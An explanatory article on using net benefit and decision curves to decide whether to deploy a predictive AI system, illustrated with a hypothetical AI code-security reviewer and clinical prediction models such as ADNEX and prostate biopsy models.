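# Net benefit thresholds for deciding whether to deploy an AI system

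## What a deployment decision has to settle

Net benefit measures the good a predictive system does in use minus the harm. Statisticians developed it for clinical prediction models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will develop one, but the same reasoning applies to other systems whose outputs lead someone to act. It is meant to help an organisation decide, before deployment, whether using a particular system in a particular setting is better than not using it, given the consequences.

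Deciding whether to deploy an AI system requires knowing more than how good the system is. A system worth having in one hospital or company can be useless in another, because the problem it looks for is rarer there or because the staff use its output differently. The decision also requires specifying what would happen without the system. The alternative might be to act on every case, to act on none, or to leave the matter to the people who handle it now.

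Suppose a software company is considering an AI reviewer that reads each code change its programmers submit and estimates the probability that the change contains a security flaw, a mistake that an attacker could exploit. If the probability reaches a set cutoff, the reviewer flags the change and an engineer examines it before it goes into the code. Other changes go straight in. For simplicity, assume the engineer always finds a flaw when there is one. The company first tests the reviewer on 1,000 old changes, of which it knows that 100 have a flaw and 900 do not. The reviewer flags 80 of the flawed changes and 90 of the sound ones.

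| | Change has a flaw | Change is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A "positive" here is a flag, and it is true or false depending on whether the flaw is there. After a true positive, the engineer repairs a flaw that would otherwise have reached customers. A false positive takes some of the engineer's time and delays a programmer who did nothing wrong. A false negative is a flaw that goes live, and a true negative is a sound change that goes in without delay.

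### The usual measures

Most of the standard measures are fractions of the numbers in that table, and they differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases in which the event is present | 100 of 1,000 changes have a flaw: 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the event that the system flags | 80 of 100 flawed changes: 80% |
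| Specificity | Share of cases without the event that the system leaves alone | 810 of 900 sound changes: 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases in which the event is present | 80 of 170 flagged changes: 47% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged cases in which the event is absent | 810 of 830 unflagged changes: 98% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system classifies correctly | 890 of 1,000 changes: 89% |

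A system's sensitivity can be much higher than its positive predictive value, though people often confuse the two. In the example, the reviewer catches four flaws in five, yet more than half of the changes it flags have nothing wrong with them. Sound changes outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

Two further measures concern the probabilities behind the flags. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the reviewer gives 50 changes a 30% probability of having a flaw, about 15 of them should have one. A system can be well calibrated without being useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who assigns the same probability to everything. Similarly, a reviewer that put 10% on each of the 1,000 changes would be perfectly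 calibrated but would not help the engineer choose which ones to open.

The other is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of sound changes wrongly flagged, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed change has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is what coin-flipping would achieve, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the flag itself is the only score, the flawed change ranks higher in 64,800 pairs and lower in 1,800. The remaining 23,400 are ties, and each of these counts as half. That comes to 76,500 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.85. (Using the full probabilities in place of the flags would change the figure, usually upwards.)

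### Why accuracy and AUC leave the question open

If the company decided by accuracy, it would not install the reviewer, even though the reviewer would catch 80 flaws that otherwise get through. The reviewer is 89% accurate. Accepting all 1,000 changes with no security checks is 90% accurate, because 900 of them are sound.

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes across 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results and found that 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. Someone living in one of those districts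 might have thought the warnings were worth the false alarms, but the percentage correct was no help in deciding that.

The reason is that accuracy counts every error the same. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) assigns separate weights to false positives and false negatives, which add up to one, and defines a system's regret as its weighted errors per case. When both weights are one half, accuracy equals one minus twice the regret. The AI reviewer makes 90 false positives and 20 false negatives per 1,000 changes, so its regret is ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.055 and its accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.89. Choosing the most accurate system therefore means choosing the one that would do the least harm if a needless review and a missed flaw were equally harmful.

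Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, so it isn't neutral, even though nobody has to state how bad each error is. Treating errors as equal is often strange. In criminal sentencing, as the *Critique* points out, it would put wrongful imprisonment on a par with wrongful release, which most legal systems reject.

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is an improvement because it distinguishes the two kinds of error, but it doesn't settle whether to deploy a model. According to the summary of *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), such statistics cannot show whether a model would do more good than harm in practice. Answering that also requires a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, which neither statistic includes.

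AUC covers every possible cutoff and does not reward a system for flagging nothing, but it can rate two quite different systems as equal. Suppose a second vendor offers the company a reviewer that flags more changes, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On the same 1,000 changes, it catches 90 flaws and raises 180 false alarms. Its AUC, computed from the flags, is again 0.85, while the first reviewer has higher accuracy, at 89% to 81%. The company has to decide whether catching 10 more flaws is worth 90 more needless reviews, or nine reviews per flaw. It very likely is for a bank's payment system but may well not be for an internal tool that holds no sensitive data, so two companies with the same test results could rightly buy different products.

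AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would decline a biopsy he needs. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a milder case, with two real models for predicting the result of a prostate biopsy. One had the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat off. A doctor who knows both facts still does not know which model to use, because there is no common unit for weighing ranking against calibration.

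AUC does include assumptions about how bad each type of error is. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC is an average of regret over many weightings of the two errors. Flores and colleagues stress that these weightings follow the distribution of the model's own scores. If most of the AI reviewer's scores lie near 5%, the average mostly reflects users for whom a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not any such user exists. The model's estimates of how likely flaws are therefore determine how heavily AUC weights missing them, and there is no reason to expect that weighting to match the actual harm, although rare events are often the more harmful ones.

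A ranking measure is the right one when the engineers have time for a fixed number of changes each week, whatever the scores. Flagging one change then means dropping another, so only the order of the changes matters. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for cases like this where the size of the quota is not known in advance. They also trace AUC's popularity to the period when it entered machine learning. Widely used methods then produced badly calibrated probabilities, so a measure of pure ranking was useful to the people developing them. The AI reviewer has no such quota. It flags each change or leaves it unflagged on that change's own merits, and deciding how much harm each kind of error does requires information from outside the model.

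### What researchers report

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system will mostly find the measures just described in published results. The *Critique* by Flores and colleagues includes a survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). The survey used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read each paper, pick out those with binary classifiers (systems that sort cases into two classes, as the code reviewer does) and record which measures they used.

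| Conference | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 55.8% | not the leading measure |
| FAccT | 61.3% | not the leading measure |
| CHIL | 33.6% | 78.8% |

Accuracy was the most common measure at the first two conferences, and AUC at the health conference. A second review of the papers with binary classifiers, using a more capable model, confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a few papers by hand. They found the records of accuracy and AUC reliable, but whether a paper used precision (another name for positive predictive value) as a separate measure was sometimes a judgement call.

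The survey is better evidence about the numbers a buyer will find in the literature than about how organisations decide. A paper that introduces a new training method, for example, may not be about any particular use, in which case it has no costs to include. Still, a buyer with only an accuracy figure is worse off than Finley's readers were. Finley's table, which Murphy reprints, gave the number of forecasts of each kind and how many of them came true. His critics could work out all four counts from it, which nobody can do from a percentage alone. The four counts would be much more useful to a buyer, since anyone can apply their own costs to them.

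### Where the idea comes from

The alternative, valuing predictions by their consequences, began as a reply to Finley. In November 1884 the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, with a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy considers it quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of forecasts. Peirce assigned a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false positive, then divided the total by the number of predictions. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains that the modern net benefit is this average divided by the profit from a true positive. In 1922 the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström analysed weather warnings using two amounts, the cost of protection and the loss from bad weather without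 it. In this cost–loss model, protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss, so a grower who can cover a crop for $10 and stands to lose $100 should cover it if frost is more than 10% likely. Medicine independently developed much the same idea. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who must decide on a treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. As Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999) recount in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the benefit in their model is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without, and the cost is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. Together these determine a treatment threshold, the probability of illness above which treating is the better choice. Finally, in *Decision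 curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) sought a way to compare prediction models that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data on which researchers had tested the models. Their decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

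## How net benefit is calculated

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Suppose the AI reviewer correctly puts the probability of a flaw in a code change at p. The engineer can examine the change or let it through. If there is a flaw, examining the change brings a benefit B, which is how much better off the company is with the flaw repaired than live. If there is no flaw, examining it does a harm H, the engineer's time and the programmer's delay. On average, a review therefore gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, and it is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) starts from the same comparison for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient.

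At one particular probability the gain and the loss are equal, and the company has no reason to prefer either course. That probability is the threshold, t:

tB = (1 − t)H

Solving for t gives

t = H/(H + B)

and dividing both sides of the first equation by (1 − t)B gives the harm–benefit ratio:

H/B = t/(1 − t)

If a needless review costs the company $100 and catching a flaw saves it $900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%, and the harm–benefit ratio is 1/9. The company will then accept at most nine needless reviews for each flaw it catches.

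To set the threshold, the company needs to know only how many times worse or better one outcome is than the other, not what a needless review costs or what catching a flaw saves. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the example of a urologist who is willing to biopsy at most ten men to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so the urologist's threshold is 10%. How many biopsies to accept is a value judgement that cannot be derived from test data.

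### The formula

Now suppose the company runs the reviewer on N changes, with TP true positives and FP false positives. Compared with reviewing nothing, it gains TP × B and loses FP × H. Dividing the difference by N gives the average gain per change, and dividing again by B removes the need to know B and H separately:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to catching seven flaws in every 100 changes with no false alarms.

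The default strategies fit the same formula. Acting on no case produces no positives of either kind, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. Acting on every case turns all the cases with the event into true positives and all the others into false positives. If the prevalence is π, the net benefit is

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) = (π − t)/(1 − t)

This equals the prevalence, π, when t is 0, falls to zero when t equals π, and then falls without limit as t approaches 100%. The highest possible net benefit is π, which a perfect system would have at every threshold.

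For the AI reviewer, with 80 true positives and 90 false positives in 1,000 changes, the net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.08 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.07.

| Threshold | Harm–benefit ratio | AI reviewer | Review every change | Review no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.010 | −0.800 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the reviewer is clearly better than examining every change or examining none. Examining all 1,000 changes would catch 100 flaws but require 900 needless reviews. At this threshold, catching one flaw is worth nine needless reviews, so the net benefit would be zero, the same as examining none.

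At a threshold of 2%, a missed flaw is as bad as 49 needless reviews. Compared with examining everything, the reviewer saves the engineer 810 needless reviews but misses 20 flaws, which are as bad as 980 needless reviews, so the company should examine everything. At a threshold of 50%, a missed flaw is as bad as one needless review. The reviewer's 90 false alarms outweigh its 80 catches, so using it is worse than examining nothing. Comparing accuracy led to the same conclusion, by the same margin.

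The formula also helps choose between the two vendors' products, which had the same AUC. The second reviewer catches 90 flaws and raises 180 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.09 − 0.18 × 1/9 = 0.07, the same as the first reviewer's. At 5%, which might suit the bank's payment system, the second reviewer has the higher net benefit, 0.081 compared with 0.075. At 20%, which might suit the internal tool, the first has the higher net benefit, 0.058 compared with 0.045.

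### The useful range of a system with a fixed cutoff

If a system gives only a yes or no, or its cutoff is fixed, the four counts are the same at every threshold. Two of the usual measures then give its useful range, the thresholds at which it is better than both defaults.

The system is better than acting on no case when its net benefit is above zero, which means that

TP × (1 − t) > FP × t

Adding TP × t to both sides gives TP > t × (TP + FP), or TP/(TP + FP) > t. The ratio TP/(TP + FP) is the positive predictive value.

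For the comparison with acting on every case, subtract that strategy's net benefit from the system's. Acting on every case would also catch the FN events that the system misses, but it would add TN needless interventions. The difference is therefore

(TN/N) × t/(1 − t) − FN/N

This is above zero when t × TN > (1 − t) × FN, which rearranges to t > FN/(FN + TN). The right-hand side is the share of unflagged cases in which the event is present, or 1 minus the negative predictive value. A system with a fixed cutoff is therefore better than both defaults exactly when

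1 − negative predictive value < t < positive predictive value

For the AI reviewer, the limits are 20/830 and 80/170, or 2.4% and 47%. If the company's threshold is below 2.4%, even the unflagged changes are risky enough to examine, so the flags don't affect what the engineer should do. If the threshold is above 47%, even the flagged changes aren't worth examining.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the example of a hypothetical blood marker used to decide which men need a biopsy. Of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, 25 have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer, which is a sensitivity of 88%. Of the 28 men with a negative result, 3 (10.7%) have high-grade cancer, so a doctor who considers a biopsy worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more would want to biopsy them too.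 At that threshold, net benefit is also slightly higher for a biopsy in every man (0.167) than for following the marker (0.164).

If a system has a useful range, the prevalence always lies inside it, because the prevalence is an average of the range's two limits, weighted by the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. The system's lead over the better default is largest when the threshold equals the prevalence. The 10% threshold in the AI reviewer example is therefore the one most favourable to the reviewer, since 10% of the changes have a flaw.

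A system that reports probabilities is more flexible because its users can set the cutoff to their own threshold. The counts then change with the threshold. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) proves that the two conditions still hold as long as one recalculates the predictive values at each threshold.

A model can lose its advantage over the defaults if its cutoff doesn't move with the threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease within 30 years to records of 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 had died of it. When the cutoff moved with the threshold, the model had a higher net benefit than both defaults at thresholds from about 15% to 50%. They then fixed the cutoff at 30.6%, which maximised sensitivity plus specificity. Net benefit fell below that of one default or the other soon after the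 threshold moved away from 30.6%.

### Reading a decision curve

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the procedure for drawing a decision curve. The analyst chooses a threshold, counts as positive every case whose predicted probability is at least that high, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. The analyst then repeats this for the other thresholds of interest, for any competing systems, and for acting on every case. Acting on no case has a net benefit of zero at every threshold, so its curve is a horizontal line at zero.

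The example model predicts the result of a prostate biopsy from two blood measurements, the man's age and a physical examination. The data came from 740 men, of whom 192 (26%) had cancer. The figures for performing a biopsy on every man follow from this prevalence.

| Threshold | Model | Biopsy every man | Biopsy no man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.159 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.094 | −0.139 | 0 |

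(The researchers fitted the model to the same 740 men, which tends to flatter a model, though with four predictors and 192 cancers probably not by much.)

The reader first decides which range of thresholds on the horizontal axis matters. Vickers and colleagues thought that men's thresholds for a biopsy might run from 10% to 40%, since a man with a threshold of 50% would have to consider a needless biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. Within that range, the strategy with the highest line at a given threshold is the best one for people with that threshold. The model's line was highest across almost the whole range, so doctors could recommend the model without agreeing on a precise threshold. If two lines cross within the range, the best strategy depends on the person's threshold.

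A curve can also show that a well-established model is no help. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk in the United Kingdom. QRISK, built on British data, had a higher net benefit than the better-known Framingham model. At one widely used cutoff, the Framingham model's net benefit was zero or negative, so using it there would have been no better than treating nobody.

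Many people still find these graphs confusing. In their guide to interpreting them, Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who said he had met only a couple of people who could explain the curves. They suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", with people more worried about missing the disease on the left and people more worried about the intervention on the right.

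### Converting a difference into cases

A difference in net benefit is easier to judge as a number of cases. At any threshold t, an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 cases with no change in false positives, or (1 − t)/t fewer false positives per 100 cases with no change in true positives (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*). That is nine fewer false positives at a threshold of 10% and three fewer at 25%.

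Which version to use depends on what people would do without the system. If the company currently reviews nothing, the AI reviewer's 0.07 is worth seven flaws caught per 100 changes. If it currently reviews everything, talk of extra flaws caught makes little sense, because the engineer already catches them all. Vickers and colleagues recommend stating the result as interventions avoided in such cases:

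Interventions avoided per case = (net benefit of the system − net benefit of acting on every case) × (1 − t)/t

For the reviewer at 10% this is 0.07 × 9 = 0.63, equivalent to avoiding 63 needless reviews per 100 changes without missing a flaw. In every 100 changes, the reviewer actually spares the engineer 81 needless reviews but misses two flaws. Each missed flaw counts as nine needless reviews, so the net figure is 81 − 18 = 63.

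The version of net benefit used can change how a graph looks, but not which system is best. Rousson and Zumbrunn compared their heart disease model with a simpler one that used only cholesterol. At a threshold of 15%, the two looked about equal on an ordinary decision curve. When they plotted the benefit to untreated people instead, which amounts to counting interventions avoided, the fuller model was visibly better. Both graphs showed the same underlying difference, but the second multiplied it by 0.85/0.15, or nearly six. A reader who dismisses a small gap at a low threshold may therefore overlook many needless interventions that the better model would avoid.

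### The cost of running the system

The calculation so far assumes that the AI reviewer is free to run. Suppose it costs $9 per change. Catching a flaw is worth $900, so this cost is equivalent to losing 9/900 = 0.01 true positives per change, and the net benefit at a threshold of 10% falls from 0.07 to 0.06. The reviewer would stop being worthwhile at a cost of 0.07 × $900 = $63 per change.

When there are no prices, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking how many cases one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade cancer is treating the harm of each scan as 1/30, or 0.033, of the benefit of finding one cancer. One subtracts 0.033 from the model's net benefit at every threshold, but not from that of the default strategies, which do not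 need the scan.

A running cost narrows the useful range from both ends. At a cost of 0.01 per change, the AI reviewer's range shrinks from between 2.4% and 47% to between 3.6% and 44%. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* derives similar limits for the probability of disease before anyone runs the test. With the company's threshold at 10%, and if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, those formulas make the $9 reviewer worth running where between 2.6% and 30% of changes have a flaw. (If only 1% did, it would not be worth running even for free.)

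Some burdens, such as the effort of installing a system and learning to use it, are hard to include in the calculation. Vickers and colleagues allow these to be judged informally. In one of their examples, a doctor would ask whether preventing 39 biopsies justifies calculating a model's prediction for 100 patients. It probably does if the model needs only a routine blood test, but may not if it needs an invasive procedure.

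### A published example: ovarian tumours

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using information available before surgery. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between an advanced operation, suited to cancer, and a more conservative one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model's performance in 894 women who were not among the 5,909 patients used to develop it. Of these 894 women, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour.

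Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated correctly. At 40%, a surgeon would accept only three needless operations for every two tumours treated correctly. The results below use the commonly recommended threshold of 10%.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
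| Probability below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443. This is close to the maximum of 0.485, but giving every woman the advanced operation would already have a net benefit of (0.485 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.428. The model adds about 0.014, which at this threshold is equivalent to 13 fewer needless advanced operations per 100 women. That is a real improvement for the patients, but the figure of 0.443 alone does not show its size.

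Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults at all thresholds from 5% to 40%. This result assumes that surgeons set the cutoff to match their threshold. Of the women below the 10% cutoff, 6.3% had a malignant tumour. If a hospital fixed the cutoff at 10%, the patients of a surgeon with a 5% threshold would be better off if she ignored the model and gave them all the advanced operation. This follows from the shortcut, because 6.3% is above her threshold.

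### Regret and cost curves

Since the formula for net benefit contains only true and false positives, it can seem to ignore the other two outcomes. In fact B compares a true positive with a false negative, and H compares a false positive with a true negative, so all four are included. The link with regret makes this easier to see. With a weight of t on false positives and 1 − t on false negatives,

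Regret = t × FP/N + (1 − t) × FN/N

Every case with the event is either a true positive or a false negative, so TP/N = π − FN/N. Putting this into the formula for net benefit gives

Net benefit = π − FN/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t) = π − regret/(1 − t)

Flores and colleagues state this as a theorem. For the AI reviewer at a 10% threshold, regret is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.027, so net benefit is again 0.10 − 0.027/0.9 = 0.07. π and 1 − t are the same for every system compared on the same cases at the same threshold, so the system with the highest net benefit has the least regret.

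Computer scientists use the cost curve for the same purpose. It plots a system's loss, which is proportional to regret, against the relative cost of the two errors. Millard and colleagues show that its horizontal axis is the same as a decision curve's. Unlike on a decision curve, lower is better. Acting on every case gives a straight line that rises from zero, and acting on no case gives one that falls to zero. The two lines cross where t equals the prevalence.

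Cost curves come in two versions, which set the cutoff differently. In a Brier curve the cutoff equals t, as in a decision curve. The original version uses whichever cutoff has the lowest loss on the test data. The gap between the two shows how much a system loses because its probabilities are miscalibrated. For ADNEX, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless advanced operation puts t at 10%, but the best cutoff was 6%. By the formula above, using 6% would have raised net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.446. Millard and colleagues propose adding a line to decision curves for net benefit at the best cutoff, so that readers can see how much could be gained from better calibration.

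A more important difference between Brier curves and decision curves arises when summarizing a range of thresholds in a single number. The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), but the area under a decision curve has no such meaning. Net benefit counts a true positive as 1 at every threshold, and Millard and colleagues point out that this is often wrong when the threshold varies between patients. Older men, for example, may have a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy partly because they have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer. A true positive is then worth less to them than to younger men, and adding up net benefit across the two groups would hide this difference.

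The Brier score averages regret over every threshold from 0 to 100%, including many that nobody would use. Flores and colleagues therefore average regret only over a plausible range. They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment with tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had adjusted to perform well near 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the least regret between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.000545 against 0.000662, so anyone choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

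### The 2025 reporting guidance

In December 2025 *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version of the work by Van Calster and colleagues, as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It reviews 32 measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome and recommends that researchers always report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
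- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, separately for people with and without the event

The guidance sets two standards for measures. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model which reports the true probabilities gets the best possible score on average. It should also either leave out the consequences of errors or account for them correctly. Net benefit meets both standards, as does expected cost, which the preprint recommends as an alternative. Accuracy is not proper at most thresholds doctors use. When the researchers corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, while its net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

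F1 is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both standards. It is a popular average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that ignores true negatives. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) shows how F1 can mislead, using hypothetical cancer tests with a prevalence of 20% and a threshold of 5%. The most specific test had the highest F1, at 60%, but its net benefit was 0.116, below the 0.158 for treating everyone as positive. The most sensitive test had the highest net benefit, at 0.176, but its F1 was 48%.

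Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg co-wrote the guidance and had been recommending decision curves for years, so it is not an outside endorsement of net benefit.

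## How the harm–benefit ratio is set

### Asking people

The simplest way to find the ratio is to ask people how many false alarms they would accept for one correct detection. The company with the AI reviewer could ask its engineers how many flawless changes they would review to catch one flaw. An answer of nine gives the 10% threshold used so far. The question must make clear whether the number includes the flawed change, because "two reviews per flaw" means a threshold of 50%, while "two needless reviews per flaw" means 33%.

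*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to talk to clinical experts and patient focus groups, then choose the threshold before analysing a model's usefulness. Someone who has already seen the results may favour thresholds at which the model looks good.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two bowel scans that look for cancer and for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard scan detects 85% of cancers. The enhanced scan detects 95% but raises more false alarms, each of which leads to a needless colonoscopy. With cancer present in 0.2% of people, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened. The researchers varied the number of extra false alarms, up to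 4,250, to find the point at which each participant preferred the standard scan. They did the same for polyps.

| Median number of extra false positives accepted | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| For one more cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| For one more person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

For cancer, these answers correspond to thresholds of about 0.02% and 0.08%. (The polyp figures appear to count false positives as if none of the 5,000 people had polyps. Counting only the 3,750 without them gives about 16 and 4.5.)

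The patients' figure for cancer is the highest number the researchers offered, and 27 of the 72 patients whose answers they analysed would not give up the enhanced scan however many false alarms it caused. The researchers had told them that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, finding one cancer that treatment might not cure would mean eight or nine perforations from 4,250 needless colonoscopies. Some patients may think this worthwhile, but others probably hadn't understood the numbers. About a third of the participants who at first accepted any number of false alarms changed their minds after seeing slides about the harms.

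Many people may have no ratio to report. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 adults in the United Kingdom to choose between screening programmes with different benefits and harms. About two-thirds were so keen on screening that, according to the fitted model, they would probably choose a programme with only harms. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Averaged over everyone, the model's coefficients imply that preventing one death was worth roughly 150 false positives. That is far fewer than Boone's patients accepted for finding one cancer, even though preventing a death is worth more. Answers to such surveys clearly depend a lot on how researchers ask the question, so a wide range is safer than a single figure.

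### Why a statistic cannot supply the threshold

Developers often avoid the question by searching for the cutoff that maximises some statistic on their test data. A common choice is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and that it implicitly makes the prevalence the best threshold. The second point follows from the formula for net benefit. Written in terms of sensitivity and specificity, with t set equal to the prevalence π, it becomes

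π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × π/(1 − π) = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Maximising the Youden index therefore maximises net benefit for someone whose threshold equals the prevalence. Rousson and Zumbrunn chose their fixed cutoff of 30.6% in this way, and it was very close to the 30.1% of people in their data who had died of heart disease.

The AI reviewer's company has a threshold of 10%, which matches the share of its changes that have a flaw, so the index would do no harm there. But if its programmers improved until only 1% of changes had a flaw, the index would count a flaw as equal to 99 needless reviews instead of nine, even though neither the harm from a flaw nor the work of a review had changed.

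Even researchers who state how much worse one error is than another sometimes set the threshold by optimising a statistic instead. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained models to detect opioid misuse, counting a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. With calibrated probabilities, that puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. Yet they chose the cutoff for their tuned model by maximising F1, which ignores the 3:1 ratio. They also included the weight of a missed case among the settings for their automated search, with candidate values of 1, 2, 3 and 5, although such a search can only find which weight makes a model score well, not how bad it is to miss someone who needs help.

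### Whose ratio counts

In the study by Boone and colleagues, patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms per cancer as professionals did. This may be because professionals know better what a colonoscopy involves, but the groups also differed in age. All the patients were 55 or older, while just over half the professionals were under 35 and had less reason to worry about bowel cancer.

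People who disagree about the harm–benefit ratio do not need to settle the disagreement if each decides only for themselves, because each can apply their own threshold to the model's probability. The disagreement matters when one threshold applies to everyone, or when one party sets the threshold and another bears the harm.

The AI reviewer is an example of the latter. Catching a flaw saves the company $900, but that figure leaves out its customers' losses. Suppose each flaw that goes live costs customers a further $3,600. The benefit of catching one is then $4,500, and the threshold falls from 10% to 100/4,600, or 2.2%. This is just below the reviewer's useful range, which starts at 2.4%, so an engineer should examine every change if everyone's losses are counted. If the company considers only its own losses, it should use the reviewer and let 20 flaws through in every 1,000 changes. Its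 threshold would also fall to 2.2% if it had to compensate its customers.

The vendor's interests may also differ. A vendor that fears blame for missed flaws might set a low default cutoff, while one that doesn't want to annoy programmers might set a high one.

A language model that recommends actions applies some ratio even if nobody has chosen one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied this using written medical cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. Of the 576 cases in the main analysis, 64 were emergencies. The service had recommended an emergency department for only 48% of these, and for about 10% of the other cases. The researchers asked several language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers let them work out which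 ratio best explained each model's decisions.

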